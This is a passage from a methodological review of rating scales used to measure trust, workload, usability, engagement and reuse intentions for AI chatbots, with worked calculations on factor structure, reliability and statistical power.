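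Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues reported. Even −0.70 overstates the relationship because it pools all four videos. Nearly everyone who watched the sky-is-brown chatbot gave low trust and high distrust ratings, which alone creates a negative correlation. The published means and standard deviations imply that the correlation was only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, so their trust scores explain about a fifth of the variation in their distrust scores.

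Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the five distrust items without reversing them, average the seven trust items separately, and never combine the two scores. They give the example of someone who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but always checks the scientific references it supplies. That person has high trust and high distrust, both justified, and this would not be visible in a combined score.

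### Distrust or just negative wording

The second factor could also come from the wording of the items, since TIAS words all its distrust items unfavourably and all its trust items favourably. Some respondents misread or skim past unfavourable statements, and some tick high numbers whatever the statement. Either habit makes the unfavourable items correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it has distorted questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites. They still prefer two factors because theorists have long argued that trust and distrust are different.

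The main statistical support for separating trust from distrust comes from a questionnaire on participants' emotions. Trust correlated with positive emotion at 0.41, and distrust at only −0.17. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations should be the same size. But a habit of ticking high numbers could also produce this pattern. If the true correlations were 0.29 and −0.29, and the habit raised both by about 0.12, the results would be 0.41 and −0.17. The correlations with negative emotion (0.46 for distrust, −0.32 for trust) fit the same explanation, with an increase of 0.07.

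Similar wording effects appear elsewhere. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used a nine-item questionnaire to measure collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive pride in one's own group. They dropped its one reversed item, which was only weakly related to the others.

To settle the question for TIAS, researchers would have to separate wording from meaning. They could add an unfavourable statement about plain lack of trust ("I would not rely on this AI for anything important") and a favourable one about motives ("The AI is open about who pays for it"), then see whether the items group by wording or by meaning. Scharowski and colleagues also suggest checking whether distrust scores and trust scores predict behaviour differently.

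Reporting two scores is safer, even for researchers who suspect that the second factor is an artefact, because readers can merge two published averages but cannot recover them from a merged score. For the chatbot with correct answers, the merged score would be (7 × 4.57 + 5 × (8 − 2.31)) / 12 = 5.04. If the second factor is an artefact, merging is the better method, because reversing some items cancels out part of the habit of ticking high numbers.

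### Cutting twelve items to three

A twelve-item scale is too long to use after every answer. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the full scale in two studies of 270 people each, used the results to build a three-item version, S-TIAS, and tested that in two more studies of about 180 people each.

Participants in these studies read a short story (a vignette) and rated the AI in it, without using an AI system themselves. In one story, a virtual assistant on a comparison website had helped the reader choose a mobile phone plan. In the good version, its top suggestion had worked out well. In the low-performance version, the plan had poor reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months. In the low-integrity version, the assistant had put paying companies at the top of the list without saying so. Other participants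 read about a self-driving car, a medical app or a flight-booking app.

Scores on the full scale dropped sharply in every bad version. For the phone-plan assistant, trust averaged 5.03 in the good version and 3.38 in the low-performance version. The researchers also asked people how readily they trust machines in general. In the performance study, this correlated with trust in the AI when the AI had performed well (0.41 for the phone-plan assistant) but hardly at all when it had performed badly (0.13). General trust in machines apparently matters less once a particular system has performed badly. How readily people trust other people was barely related to their trust in AI in any of the four studies.

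McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, although "I am wary of the system" loaded on both in their first study. That makes sense, since you can be wary of something you trust, such as a good colleague who works fast. They still averaged all twelve items, and defended this partly by citing the scale's high internal consistency. That is a weak defence, because Cronbach's alpha can be high even when a questionnaire measures two things.

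To choose items for the short version, they compared all twelve on four statistics, including each item's correlation with the total score and with people's stated intention to use the AI. Three items did best most often: "I can trust the AI assistant", "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". Ines rated the same three statements, with slightly different wording.

The alpha of S-TIAS was 0.97 in both studies. For a three-item scale, alpha equals 3r / (1 + 2r), where r is the average correlation between items, so an alpha of 0.97 implies an r of about 0.92. At that level, respondents are treating the three statements as one question, and Ines's ratings of 6, 5 and 4 would be very unusual. Under the assumptions behind alpha, any one item alone would have a reliability of about 0.92, so the other two add little. McGrath and colleagues announced that they would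 go on to test a single-item measure.

Half of the participants in the last two studies rated the AI on S-TIAS and half on the full scale. The short version separated good and bad assistants at least as well. In the performance study, the good assistant averaged 5.22 and the bad one 2.66 on the short version, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale. The bad assistant scored 0.79 points lower on the short version, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

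None of the three items is about integrity. The best-performing items all concern whether people can count on the assistant, and McGrath and colleagues take this to mean that performance matters most to people's trust. The selection method may also help explain why integrity is missing. Items were chosen partly for how well they correlated with the rest of the scale, which favours general statements over specific ones such as "The system has integrity".

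The researchers argue that the omission does little harm, because S-TIAS ratings still fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the phone-plan assistant favoured companies that paid. But in that story the reader also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. Either the bias or the bad advice could have lowered the ratings, so the study offers no evidence that S-TIAS would detect bias alone. Someone who wants to measure suspicion of bias should add some of the distrust items or write new ones.

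McGrath and colleagues tested predictive validity with three items about intentions, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Trust scores predicted the answers very well, and in each of the four studies, models that included trust, the version of the story and background details such as age explained at least 70% of the variation in intentions. But participants rated trust and intention one after the other, about an assistant they had only read about. Agreeing that you trust something is also close to agreeing that you would follow its advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not behaviour and call for studies of what people do.

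### Scales written for language models

TIAS was not designed for systems that talk, so it has no items on how it feels to talk to a system or confide in it. Several teams have written new questionnaires for chatbots. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), based on the management researcher Daniel McAllister's distinction between two kinds of trust in colleagues: cognitive trust, which rests on judging someone competent and reliable, and affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond.

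They drafted eight items and, before asking any people, had GPT-4 answer them 800 times as simulated American respondents. Each respondent was assigned an age, gender, education, income and attitude to language models. The prompt printed in the paper specifies an attitude of no trust at all. Answers based on a prescribed level of trust are bound to be consistent with each other, so the good reliability figures at this stage were weak evidence about the items.

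The team then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and excluded the 479 who had never used a language model. They used 260 of the remaining 521 responses to find the factors and the other 261 to confirm them.

De Duro and colleagues dropped two items, and the remaining six formed two factors, which they named closeness and reliance. The fit was excellent, with an RMSEA of .046 and a CFI of .995, but the two factors correlated at 0.94 in the confirmatory half of the sample. In the exploratory half, the researchers had treated factors as distinct if they correlated below 0.85. They kept both factors for theoretical reasons and because the factors' correlations with other measures differed slightly. For example, only reliance correlated with a measure of flexible thinking, at 0.07. Because people who score high on closeness nearly always score high on reliance, a single score would be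 enough for most purposes.

Some of the remaining items are odd measures of trust. One is about spending plenty of time on improving prompts, which a person might do because they don't trust the first answer. Another, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", counts towards trust, although someone who strongly agrees may be describing caution. De Duro and colleagues suspect that respondents reacted mainly to its opening words. The only item that mentioned precision and hallucinations (made-up facts) was one of the two removed. The paper also describes the answer options in one place as running from disagreement to agreement and in another as running from "never" to "always".

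*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) tested TILLMI a second time, in Italian. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original scale. The dataset contains conversations between 770 Italian adults and chatbots over four weeks, and participants answered all eight original items before each conversation. Among the 701 people who had heard of language models, the researchers found one factor instead of two. They dropped the item about having the last word but kept both items that the American analysis had removed. The resulting seven-item scale shares only five items with the American version.

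The one-factor version fitted well in the first week (RMSEA .043, CFI .998), but when Carrillo and colleagues fitted it to all four weeks together, the RMSEA rose to .110 and the CFI fell to .891. They attribute the high RMSEA to the model's complexity and point out that the fit barely worsened when they forced the items to behave the same way every week. This test of measurement invariance is meant to show whether a change in scores reflects a change in trust or a change in how people read the questions, but it is less reassuring when the starting model fits poorly.

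The Italian and American results may differ because of the translation, the country or the year, or because the American sample was too small to determine the scale's structure. Until the cause is known, "a TILLMI score" could mean either of two things, so researchers who use the scale should state which items they included.

In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 72 items from their own interviews and from existing questionnaires on trust in machines and in people. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States to shorten the list, and another 1,426 to check the result. The final scale has 22 items in four groups: affective trust ("AI is my close friend"), competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Its fit was good (RMSEA .055, CFI .956) and would also have met the stricter limits set by Scharowski and colleagues.

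Four of the five "perceived risk" items are distrust items from TIAS, almost word for word. Calling an AI deceptive and underhanded therefore counts as distrust in one study and as perceived risk in another. Factor analysis can show that items belong together, but researchers choose the factor's name, so readers comparing "distrust" and "perceived risk" across papers need to look at the items themselves.

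Sun and colleagues also found that Chinese and American respondents with the same underlying trust tended to rate some items differently, so comparing the raw national averages could be misleading.

The most influential theory of trust between people separates benevolence (meaning well) from integrity (being honest and principled), but respondents don't seem to separate them when they rate an AI. The two merged into one factor in this survey and in a study by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, in which 403 American adults rated a chatbot on eleven items meant to cover competence, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so the researchers combined them as "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust". The two-factor model still had an RMSEA of .106, which fell to .076 once they allowed for the overlap between two benevolence items that had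 almost the same meaning.

People gave these ratings before the conversation, based on one paragraph about a new AI model, so they had no evidence that could distinguish its kindness from its honesty. They might well rate the two differently after a month with an assistant that was always friendly but hid its commissions.

Separating human-like trust from functionality trust was still useful. Half of the participants read that the model was American and half that it was Chinese. Liu and colleagues found lower human-like trust in the Chinese model, but nearly the same functionality trust in both. Averaging all eleven items would have made it look as if people had slightly less trust of every kind in the Chinese model.

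All of these scales measure trust in a system, or in AI in general. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) designed TAIGHA to measure trust in one particular piece of health advice (*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*). They argue that many existing questionnaires really measure whether a system seems trustworthy, and that a patient can't sensibly judge whether a symptom checker "behaves in an underhanded manner".

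GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate items from the researchers' definitions, and an automated procedure removed those that were too similar or didn't group consistently. This left 28 items, which were cut to 10 using ratings from ten experts. Thirty members of the public then checked that the items were clear. In the last stage, 385 people in the United Kingdom read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice generated by an AI model, chose again, and filled in the scale.

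A model with two factors, again trust and distrust, fitted well (CFI .98, SRMR .03). Kopka and colleagues had built this distinction into the scale. They defined trust as being willing to follow advice because you expect it to help, and distrust as avoiding it because you expect it to harm you. The two needn't be opposites. Someone with a bad cold who is advised to gargle with salt water may expect it to do neither good nor harm, and should score low on both. The two factors could still be an effect of item wording, because items about expected harm are also unfavourable statements.

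The short form, TAIGHA-S, has two items for trust and two for distrust. Its alphas of 0.88 and 0.84 imply correlations of about 0.79 and 0.72 within each pair, so the paired items are less repetitive than those of S-TIAS. Kopka and colleagues report that their scales were more strongly associated with reliance on the advice than general trust scales were. One would expect this from questions about the advice itself, and it is a good reason to use TAIGHA for health advice, but it doesn't show that the scales would remain valid if "health" were replaced with "shopping".

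### Two common misuses

Researchers most often undo a scale's validation by replacing a few words. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use to measure trust in AI. They also altered TIAS, but they tested the altered version. Many teams can't do that, because a proper factor analysis needs hundreds of people, far more than a lab study of 40 can provide. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses to each video.

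Other precautions take less work. Researchers can copy previously tested wording, including the name for the AI, and print every item they used so that readers can spot the differences. Scharowski and colleagues also recommend that teams with small samples share their data so that others can pool it and run the analysis later.

It is also a mistake to treat the difference between answers to two different questions as a change. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders during three conversations. Beforehand, they rated their trust in AI in general on a slightly modified version of a trust questionnaire. Afterwards, they rated their trust in this chatbot on the original version. The average was 3.57 before and 3.85 after, and the researchers conclude that using the system raised trust by 0.28 points.

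The figures don't support that conclusion, because the first questionnaire asked about trust in AI systems in general and the second asked about trust in this chatbot. Participants may have thought from the start that this chatbot was better than the average AI system, in which case their trust in it needn't have changed. All but one had used chatbots before, so they had others to compare it with. The change in wording could also account for some of the difference.

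Asking about general trust beforehand is still useful as a control, as in *CRiDiT*. To measure a change, Jayasiriwardene and colleagues could have asked about this chatbot, in the same words, after the first conversation and again after the last. To find out whether the sliders caused the change, they would also have needed a group that used the same chatbot without sliders.

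## Standard scales for mental demand, helpfulness, engagement and reuse

Most of the other ratings in a chatbot questionnaire also come from longer scales, written for cockpits, office software and websites. Sun and colleagues cited three of these for the Rufus survey (the NASA-TLX, the Technology Acceptance Model and the System Usability Scale) and took only one or two statements from each. How much we can learn from a single statement depends on what the rest of its scale was meant to measure.

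### Mental demand and the NASA-TLX

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They wanted to solve the problem that people who did the same task gave very different workload ratings, partly because they meant different things by "workload". One person rated how difficult the task was, another how hard they had tried, and a third how rushed they felt. After analysing ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to simulated flights, Hart and Staveland settled on six ratings and a way of weighting them.

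Under the procedure in NASA's manual for the computerised version, people mark six lines after a task, each scored from 0 to 100. Mental demand covers thinking, deciding, calculating, remembering, looking and searching. Physical demand covers bodily activity, and temporal demand covers time pressure. The other three are effort, frustration and the person's own view of how well they performed. People then see the names of the six ratings in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a rating is chosen, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight.

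Suppose Ines fills in the index after choosing her vacuum cleaner.

| Rating | Score (0–100) | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Temporal demand | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 220 | 15 | 740 |

Her weighted score is 740 / 15 = 49.3. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, called the raw TLX, which for Ines is 220 / 6 = 36.7. The raw score is lower partly because physical demand makes up a sixth of it, and shopping by chat involves almost none. If another shopper gave the same six scores but had weights of 5 for performance, 4 for temporal demand, 3 for frustration, 2 for effort and 1 for mental demand, his weighted score would be 34.7.

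Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call the weighting obsolete. If someone chooses consistently, the most important rating always counts for a third of the score and the least important for nothing, however much each matters to that person. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend collecting the weights because they show what made the task hard for each person. Their participants read a chart, rated that task on a version of the index, and then used the index to rate the work of filling it in. For the seven people who did the full procedure, the weighted average was 65.29 and the raw average 51.81. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the raw version, and people found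 it more frustrating.

Seven people are too few to show which score is better, but a 13-point gap between scores from the same answers is a good reason not to compare a weighted score in one paper with a raw score in another. NASA's web page still describes the index as a weighted average, while Babaei and colleagues say raw scoring is now the recommended approach.

Shortened versions also change the score. *To Believe or Not To Believe* kept only mental demand, performance, effort and frustration, which would give Ines a raw score of 46 instead of the 37 she gets from all six items. The performance line also runs from good to poor, while the others run from low to high, and NASA notes in its instructions that this order has confused some people. If Ines marked 80 to mean that she had done well, her six-item raw score would rise from 37 to 47.

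Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, tested what arithmetic the index's ratings can support. They concluded that researchers can usually average one rating over a group of people, but that both ways of combining the six ratings into one score are meaningless. They recommend analysing each rating separately.

A more basic objection is that it is unclear what the index measures. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In their own experiment with the NASA-TLX and a newer workload questionnaire, they found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the differences that matter to software designers. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that workload ratings often disagree with physiological measures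 and with performance, and they question whether all three reflect a single thing called workload.

### What a single mental demand item keeps

The arguments about weights and averages don't apply to the Rufus item, "I found the interaction mentally demanding", because it is a single rating. It is probably the easiest to defend of the statements that researchers take from standard scales, since Bolton and colleagues would want mental demand reported separately anyway. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo accept single ratings if researchers make claims only about that rating and not about task load, and they think citing the NASA-TLX is then unnecessary.

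Asking only the NASA-TLX mental demand question, as a five-point agreement item, still loses some information. The original question comes with a definition, so people know that searching and remembering count as mental demand. The other NASA-TLX questions also help to interpret the answer. High mental demand with low frustration might describe someone who enjoyed comparing two good monitors, while high ratings on both might describe someone whose chatbot kept misunderstanding them. A five-point agreement rating also can't be compared with the published norms. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average NASA-TLX score was 42, and two studies in which people who only waited averaged 12.0 and 14.8.

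Even the full index is better for comparisons than for absolute judgements. Hart and Staveland doubted that people have a fixed standard of high or low workload, so they considered ratings hard to compare across different types of task. However, people ranked tasks in a consistent order. A mental demand item is therefore most useful for comparing versions of a chatbot, which the Rufus study didn't do.

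### When low demand is a bad sign

Researchers usually treat low mental demand as a success. Under Hart and Staveland's definition, low demand means that the person spent little mental effort, and whether that is good depends on the result. Suppose two shoppers ask for a high-resolution monitor and the assistant recommends one with the wrong resolution. One opens the product page, notices the mistake and spends three minutes looking for another model. The other puts the first suggestion in the basket. The second shopper will report lower demand, despite having chosen the wrong monitor.

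The performance rating doesn't fix this, because people rate their own performance. Someone who never noticed the mistake will probably rate performance as good and both effort and frustration as low, so the careless shopper would have an excellent score on all six ratings. Babaei and colleagues also note that noticing a failure can itself make a task feel harder. Errors can therefore raise reported demand only when people notice them.

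An assistant can also help without lowering ratings of mental demand, because people adjust how hard they work to keep their performance where they want it. If an assistant saves a careful shopper ten minutes of searching, she might spend them comparing more models and rate the task as just as demanding.

It also helps to separate the mental demand of chatting from that of judging the answer. Typing a question to Rufus and reading the reply takes little thought, but deciding whether the reply is true can take a lot, and a fluent assistant makes that step easy to skip. The Rufus item covers the whole interaction, while *Is That Clear?* asked only about evaluating a response. An assistant that stopped asking clarifying questions and gave longer answers might do better on the Rufus item and worse on the evaluation item.

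NASA's manual allows for ratings after each segment of a task, so researchers can ask about the two parts separately. Asking soon after each part would help, since Hart and Staveland warn that people can rate only what they remember. A rating given after six minutes may reflect the hardest moment, the average or the total, and Babaei and colleagues report that it is unclear how much each contributes.

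Even two well-timed items can't show whether people checked the assistant's answer. Researchers also need a log of the pages people opened and a measure of whether they chose well. A low mental demand rating is a good sign if people checked the facts or the assistant was right, but researchers can't tell either from the rating alone.

### Helpfulness, ease of use and reuse

The Rufus items on helpfulness, ease and future use resemble the three main parts of the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why office workers took up some programs and ignored others. In the model, finding a program useful and easy to use leads people to intend to use it, and that intention leads to use. In his 1989 paper, Davis defined perceived usefulness as the belief that a system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use as the belief that using it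 would be free of effort.

Each has six items in the final version. The usefulness items cover getting tasks done faster, performing better, being more productive, being more effective, finding the job easier and finding the system useful overall. Their reliability was 0.98, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.89. Most people evidently answered all six items similarly, so using a single usefulness item loses very little consistency.

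The larger change is in meaning. Davis's items are about a job that a person does every week, and an office worker has some idea of whether a program speeds it up. "The assistant was helpful for me to buy the product" is about one purchase that a researcher set up, and it doesn't specify the kind of help. Ines might think the chatbot saved her half an hour but that she would have found a better vacuum cleaner without it. On Davis's items she could agree about speed and disagree about effectiveness, but on the Rufus item she has to pick one number.

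Davis found that usefulness was more closely related to use than ease was. Among 112 IBM employees, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much they said they used two existing programs, compared with 0.45 for ease. Among 40 business students who had tried two graphics programs for an hour, the correlations with how much they expected to use them were 0.85 and 0.59. Both measures of use were self-reported in the same questionnaire as usefulness and ease, which tends to inflate the correlations. People who say they'll return may not do so.

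Davis's early list of ease-of-use items included one about mental effort. He cut it from the final six, but he and Viswanath Venkatesh used a similar item in an extended version of the model in 2000. This may be why Sun and colleagues cite the model as well as the NASA-TLX for their mental demand item. In Davis's model, less effort makes a system easier to use and so more attractive, whereas in Hart and Staveland's account of the NASA-TLX, people put in effort to perform well and may reasonably put in more to get a better result.

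John Brooke's System Usability Scale (1996) mainly covers ease of use and touches on other qualities. It has ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, each rated from 1 to 5. A favourable statement scores its rating minus 1, an unfavourable one scores 5 minus its rating, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. Someone who rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 scores 3 × 10 × 2.5 = 75.

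The alternation protects the score from people who tick the same number for every statement. Someone who always ticks 4 gets 3 points on each of five statements and 1 point on each of the other five, which comes to 20 × 2.5 = 50, the middle of the scale. On a single item such as "It was easy to interact with the assistant via chat", the same person would count as a fairly satisfied user. Brooke also warned that scores for individual items are not meaningful on their own, so citing his scale does little to support a single statement adapted from it.

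The first statement in Brooke's scale, about wanting to use the system frequently, resembles the Rufus item "I would love to use the assistant to shop in the future", and both are awkward for a shopping assistant. Ines may buy a vacuum cleaner once in ten years, so she could think the chatbot was excellent and honestly disagree that she would use it frequently. The Rufus item avoids frequency but adds affection. Asking whether she would use the assistant the next time she needed an appliance would be closer to what the researchers want to know.

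### Engagement

The User Engagement Scale is an unusually strong candidate for the basis of a shopping questionnaire because Heather O'Brien and Elaine Toms developed it in 2010 with online shoppers. Their version had 31 items in six groups. In 2018, O'Brien, Paul Cairns and Mark Hall re-examined it and reduced it to 30 items in four groups, with a short form of three items from each group.

The first group, focused attention, measures how absorbed people were and whether they lost track of time. The second, perceived usability, consists of statements that the system was frustrating, confusing or taxing, so researchers reverse the ratings. The third, aesthetic appeal, measures how attractive people found the system. The fourth, the reward factor, measures whether they found the experience worthwhile, rewarding and interesting.

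"The conversation with the assistant felt engaging" could refer to focused attention, aesthetics or reward, though perhaps not usability. A single rating hides most of the difference between a useful chat and an absorbing one. For example, one shopper might average 2 on focused attention, 5 on usability, 3 on aesthetics and 4 on reward because she had a quick, worthwhile chat without becoming absorbed in it. Another might average 5, 2, 3 and 4 because she spent an hour in a confusing conversation that she couldn't stop. Both have an overall engagement score of 3.5. The first result is probably better for a shopping assistant, and a researcher needs the four separate scores to tell them apart.

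The engagement scale also overlaps with the mental demand item in the Rufus survey, because saying that a system was taxing lowers a person's engagement score. If a study used both and found that demanding conversations were less engaging, part of that finding would come from asking nearly the same question twice. Scoring engagement this way also assumes that effort reduces it, which is doubtful for people who enjoy comparing specifications.

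The aesthetic appeal items fit a text chat poorly. A web shop has photographs and a layout to judge, but a chatbot inside another app may be just a text box, so people asked whether it appealed to their senses will probably rate the app. A researcher could leave those items out and report the other three groups separately, as long as the paper doesn't call the result a score on the whole scale.

All four groups record how people say they felt. App owners usually use "engagement" to mean messages, minutes or return visits, which the scale doesn't measure.

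### Scales written for conversation

None of the older scales has an item on whether a system stays on topic or understands what the user wants, but chatbot researchers have written several scales that do.

*The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest questionnaire, designed for chatbots, robots and animated characters. The researchers began with 81 studies from one conference series, which together had used 89 questionnaires to measure 189 constructs. About three quarters of the questionnaires appeared in only one paper. Over several years, more than 100 researchers helped merge the constructs and write and sort the items. The long version has 90 items in 24 groups, and the short version has one item from each group. People rate each item from −3 to 3.

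Several of the groups closely match everyday chatbot items. Usability is defined as using the agent being free from effort, which is nearly the same as Davis's definition of ease of use. Coherence means that the agent seems logical and consistent, similar to the Rufus item's wording, "logical and coherent". Engagement is how involved the user feels, which is narrower than the User Engagement Scale because it excludes visual appeal and ease of use.

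| ASAQ group | Items | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation of the single item with the full group | Correlation of ratings with experts' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 3 | .77 | .84 | .35 |
| Acceptance (willingness to interact) | 3 | .66 | .81 | .41 |
| Engagement | 3 | .68 | .77 | .41 |
| Trust | 3 | .67 | .81 | .32 |
| Coherence | 4 | .68 | .76 | .10 |

Fitrianie and colleagues take the correlations between single items and their full groups, which averaged .81 over all 24, as a sign that the short version works well. But each item is part of the group it is compared with, which guarantees a fairly high correlation. The three engagement items have an alpha of .68, which implies an average correlation between them of about .41. Any one of them would be expected to correlate with the average of all three at about .78, and the item used in the short version correlated at .77.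 That is no evidence that it is a particularly good item, and on these figures only about 41% of the variation in a single engagement rating reflects what the three items share.

The last column comes from a test in which three experts predicted whether each agent would get low, medium or high ratings. Their predictions were very accurate for human-like appearance (.92) and barely better than chance for coherence. The raters had watched a 30-second video of someone else using the agent, which is long enough to judge its appearance but gives the agent little time to contradict itself. The low figure for coherence may also mean that the experts and the public understand the word differently, or that the agents didn't differ much in coherence.

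In the two main studies, 1,066 people rated videos of 29 agents, including a dog, a fish, a zombie, the chess computer Deep Blue and the fictional assistant from the film *Her*. Fitrianie and colleagues chose a varied set so that ratings would cover the whole range, and published the averages as norms. They collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which they mention as a possible future benchmark.

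Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, have since measured reactions to a language model with two constructs, usability and trust, from a set of 24 that is apparently the ASAQ's. They built a hospital avatar that used GPT-4o and the hospital's brochures to answer questions. The 165 participants, all over 40, watched one video of a patient asking about a hip operation and another of a relative asking about delirium, and imagined themselves in each role. On a scale from 0 to 6, usability averaged 4.61 in the patient's role and 4.64 in the relative's, and trust averaged 3.92 and 4.31.

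Subtracting 3 puts the avatar's usability at about 1.6 on the ASAQ's range, below the 1.92 that Furby, a talking toy, got in the norms. Presumably people judge ease of use against what they expect a thing to do, and they expect less of a toy than of an avatar meant to answer questions about hip replacements. The study is a first use of these items on a language model, but it had no other avatar for comparison and its participants never spoke to the avatar, so it can't show whether the questionnaire works as well for language models as for the original agents.

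The second scale, BUS-11, is shorter and closer to the needs of companies. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, had 209 people look up information with 26 customer-service chatbots, which produced 1,292 completed questionnaires in four languages. BUS-11 measures coherence with a concrete statement, "The chatbot was able to keep track of context", which users can check against the conversation. It combines understanding and helpfulness in a single rating of whether the chatbot grasps what users want and helps them get it, so a chatbot that fully understood a customer's refund request but refused it would be hard to rate.

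Borsci and colleagues cut the scale from 15 items to 11 by removing those least tied to their factors. Two of the four removed items were about whether the exchange felt like an ongoing conversation and whether the chatbot could cope when the conversation became unclear. Language models are much better at both than older customer-service bots. The choice of items made sense for the bots of 2021, but someone building the scale today might well keep these two.

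The 11-item version had an alpha of 0.89 and correlated well (0.68) with UMUX-LITE, a two-item usability questionnaire. The usual analysis looks at differences between people, so a high score partly means that the person is easy to please. A company choosing between two chatbots needs the scale to separate chatbots reliably. When Borsci and colleagues analysed differences between chatbots instead, the fit was worse, with an RMSEA of 0.27, far above their limit of 0.07. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only 26 chatbots, but it leaves the more useful claim, that the scale can separate chatbots, with less support than the claim that it can separate people.

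Researchers have since tried BUS-11 on language models. Piao (2026), in *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, translated it into Chinese and collected 438 evaluations of ten chatbots from 214 people. Three of the chatbots were built on general-purpose language models (Doubao, Wenxin Yiyan and Kimi), and the others included service bots for a bank and a travel agency. Piao reports an alpha of 0.92 and three factors: how easy the functions are to reach, the quality of the interaction and the quality of the information. Privacy and response time stayed as single items, and some participants weren't sure what the privacy item meant.

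This study has problems as a retest. Piao analysed all ten chatbots together, so we don't know whether the items work the same way for language models as for bank bots. The published figures are also inconsistent. The reported alphas for the three factors (0.79, 0.91 and 0.93) imply that items within each factor correlate at between 0.65 and 0.77 on average. The three factors would then have to explain at least 83% of the variance in the nine items, but Piao reports 56%. One set of figures must be wrong or come from different data. Piao also discarded questionnaires completed in under five minutes. The pilot average was five minutes and twenty seconds, so this rule may have removed many people who were only slightly faster than average.

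Neither the ASAQ nor BUS-11 covers whether a recommendation suits the person who asked for it. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) built CRS-Que to measure this for conversational recommenders, which suggest products or songs through dialogue. They extended ResQue, an older questionnaire for recommender systems that has an item on whether the recommendations matched the user's interests. They added qualities of the conversation, such as whether the system understood the user and how good its replies were, and tested the questionnaire on two recommenders, one for exploring music and one for buying a phone.

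The Rufus survey uses one item on matching the query to cover both understanding and fit. Separate items would have been useful because an assistant that misreads a request may still happen to show something the shopper likes, and fixing that problem is different from fixing poor choices made after understanding the request.

Müller, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Yearning for Better Metrics*, had language models fill in CRS-Que for more than 10,000 conversations from ReDial, a collection of chats in which people recommend films to each other. Because the models were rating human recommenders, the study doesn't show how well CRS-Que works when people rate a language model that tries to sell them a phone.

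## Methodological studies of single items and rating scales

Most statements in the Rufus survey were the only measure of their construct. Measurement specialists have warned against this for decades. In *Single Item Measures in Psychological Science*, Allen, Iliescu and Greiff (2022) recall that using a single-item measure was once one of the surest ways to have a paper rejected by a journal. Critics object that a single answer is noisy and can't be checked against others, and that one question can't cover a broad construct. Defenders reply that some constructs are simple enough for one question and that asking more mostly tires people out.

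### What two extra items are worth

*The Efficient Measurement of Job Satisfaction* cites a review by Wanous and colleagues that put the reliability of single items about job satisfaction between 0.45 and 0.69. Suppose a single trust item has a reliability of 0.60, so that 40% of the variation in its ratings is noise. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts what happens when a researcher averages k such items, each with reliability R:

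reliability of the average = (k × R) / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

This is the alpha formula with R in place of the mean correlation. For three items it gives 1.8 / 2.2 = 0.82. The formula assumes that the items are parallel, meaning that each measures trust equally well and their errors are unrelated.

Noise widens the spread of ratings without moving the averages, so a difference between groups looks smaller relative to the spread. Measured in standard deviations, the apparent difference is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The table gives the group sizes needed for an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a true 0.5 standard deviation increase in trust from a better chatbot, at the 5% significance level.

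| Measure | Reliability | Apparent difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 |
| Three parallel items | 0.82 | 0.45 | 77 |
| Three items with errors correlated at 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 94 |
| One item | 0.60 | 0.39 | 105 |

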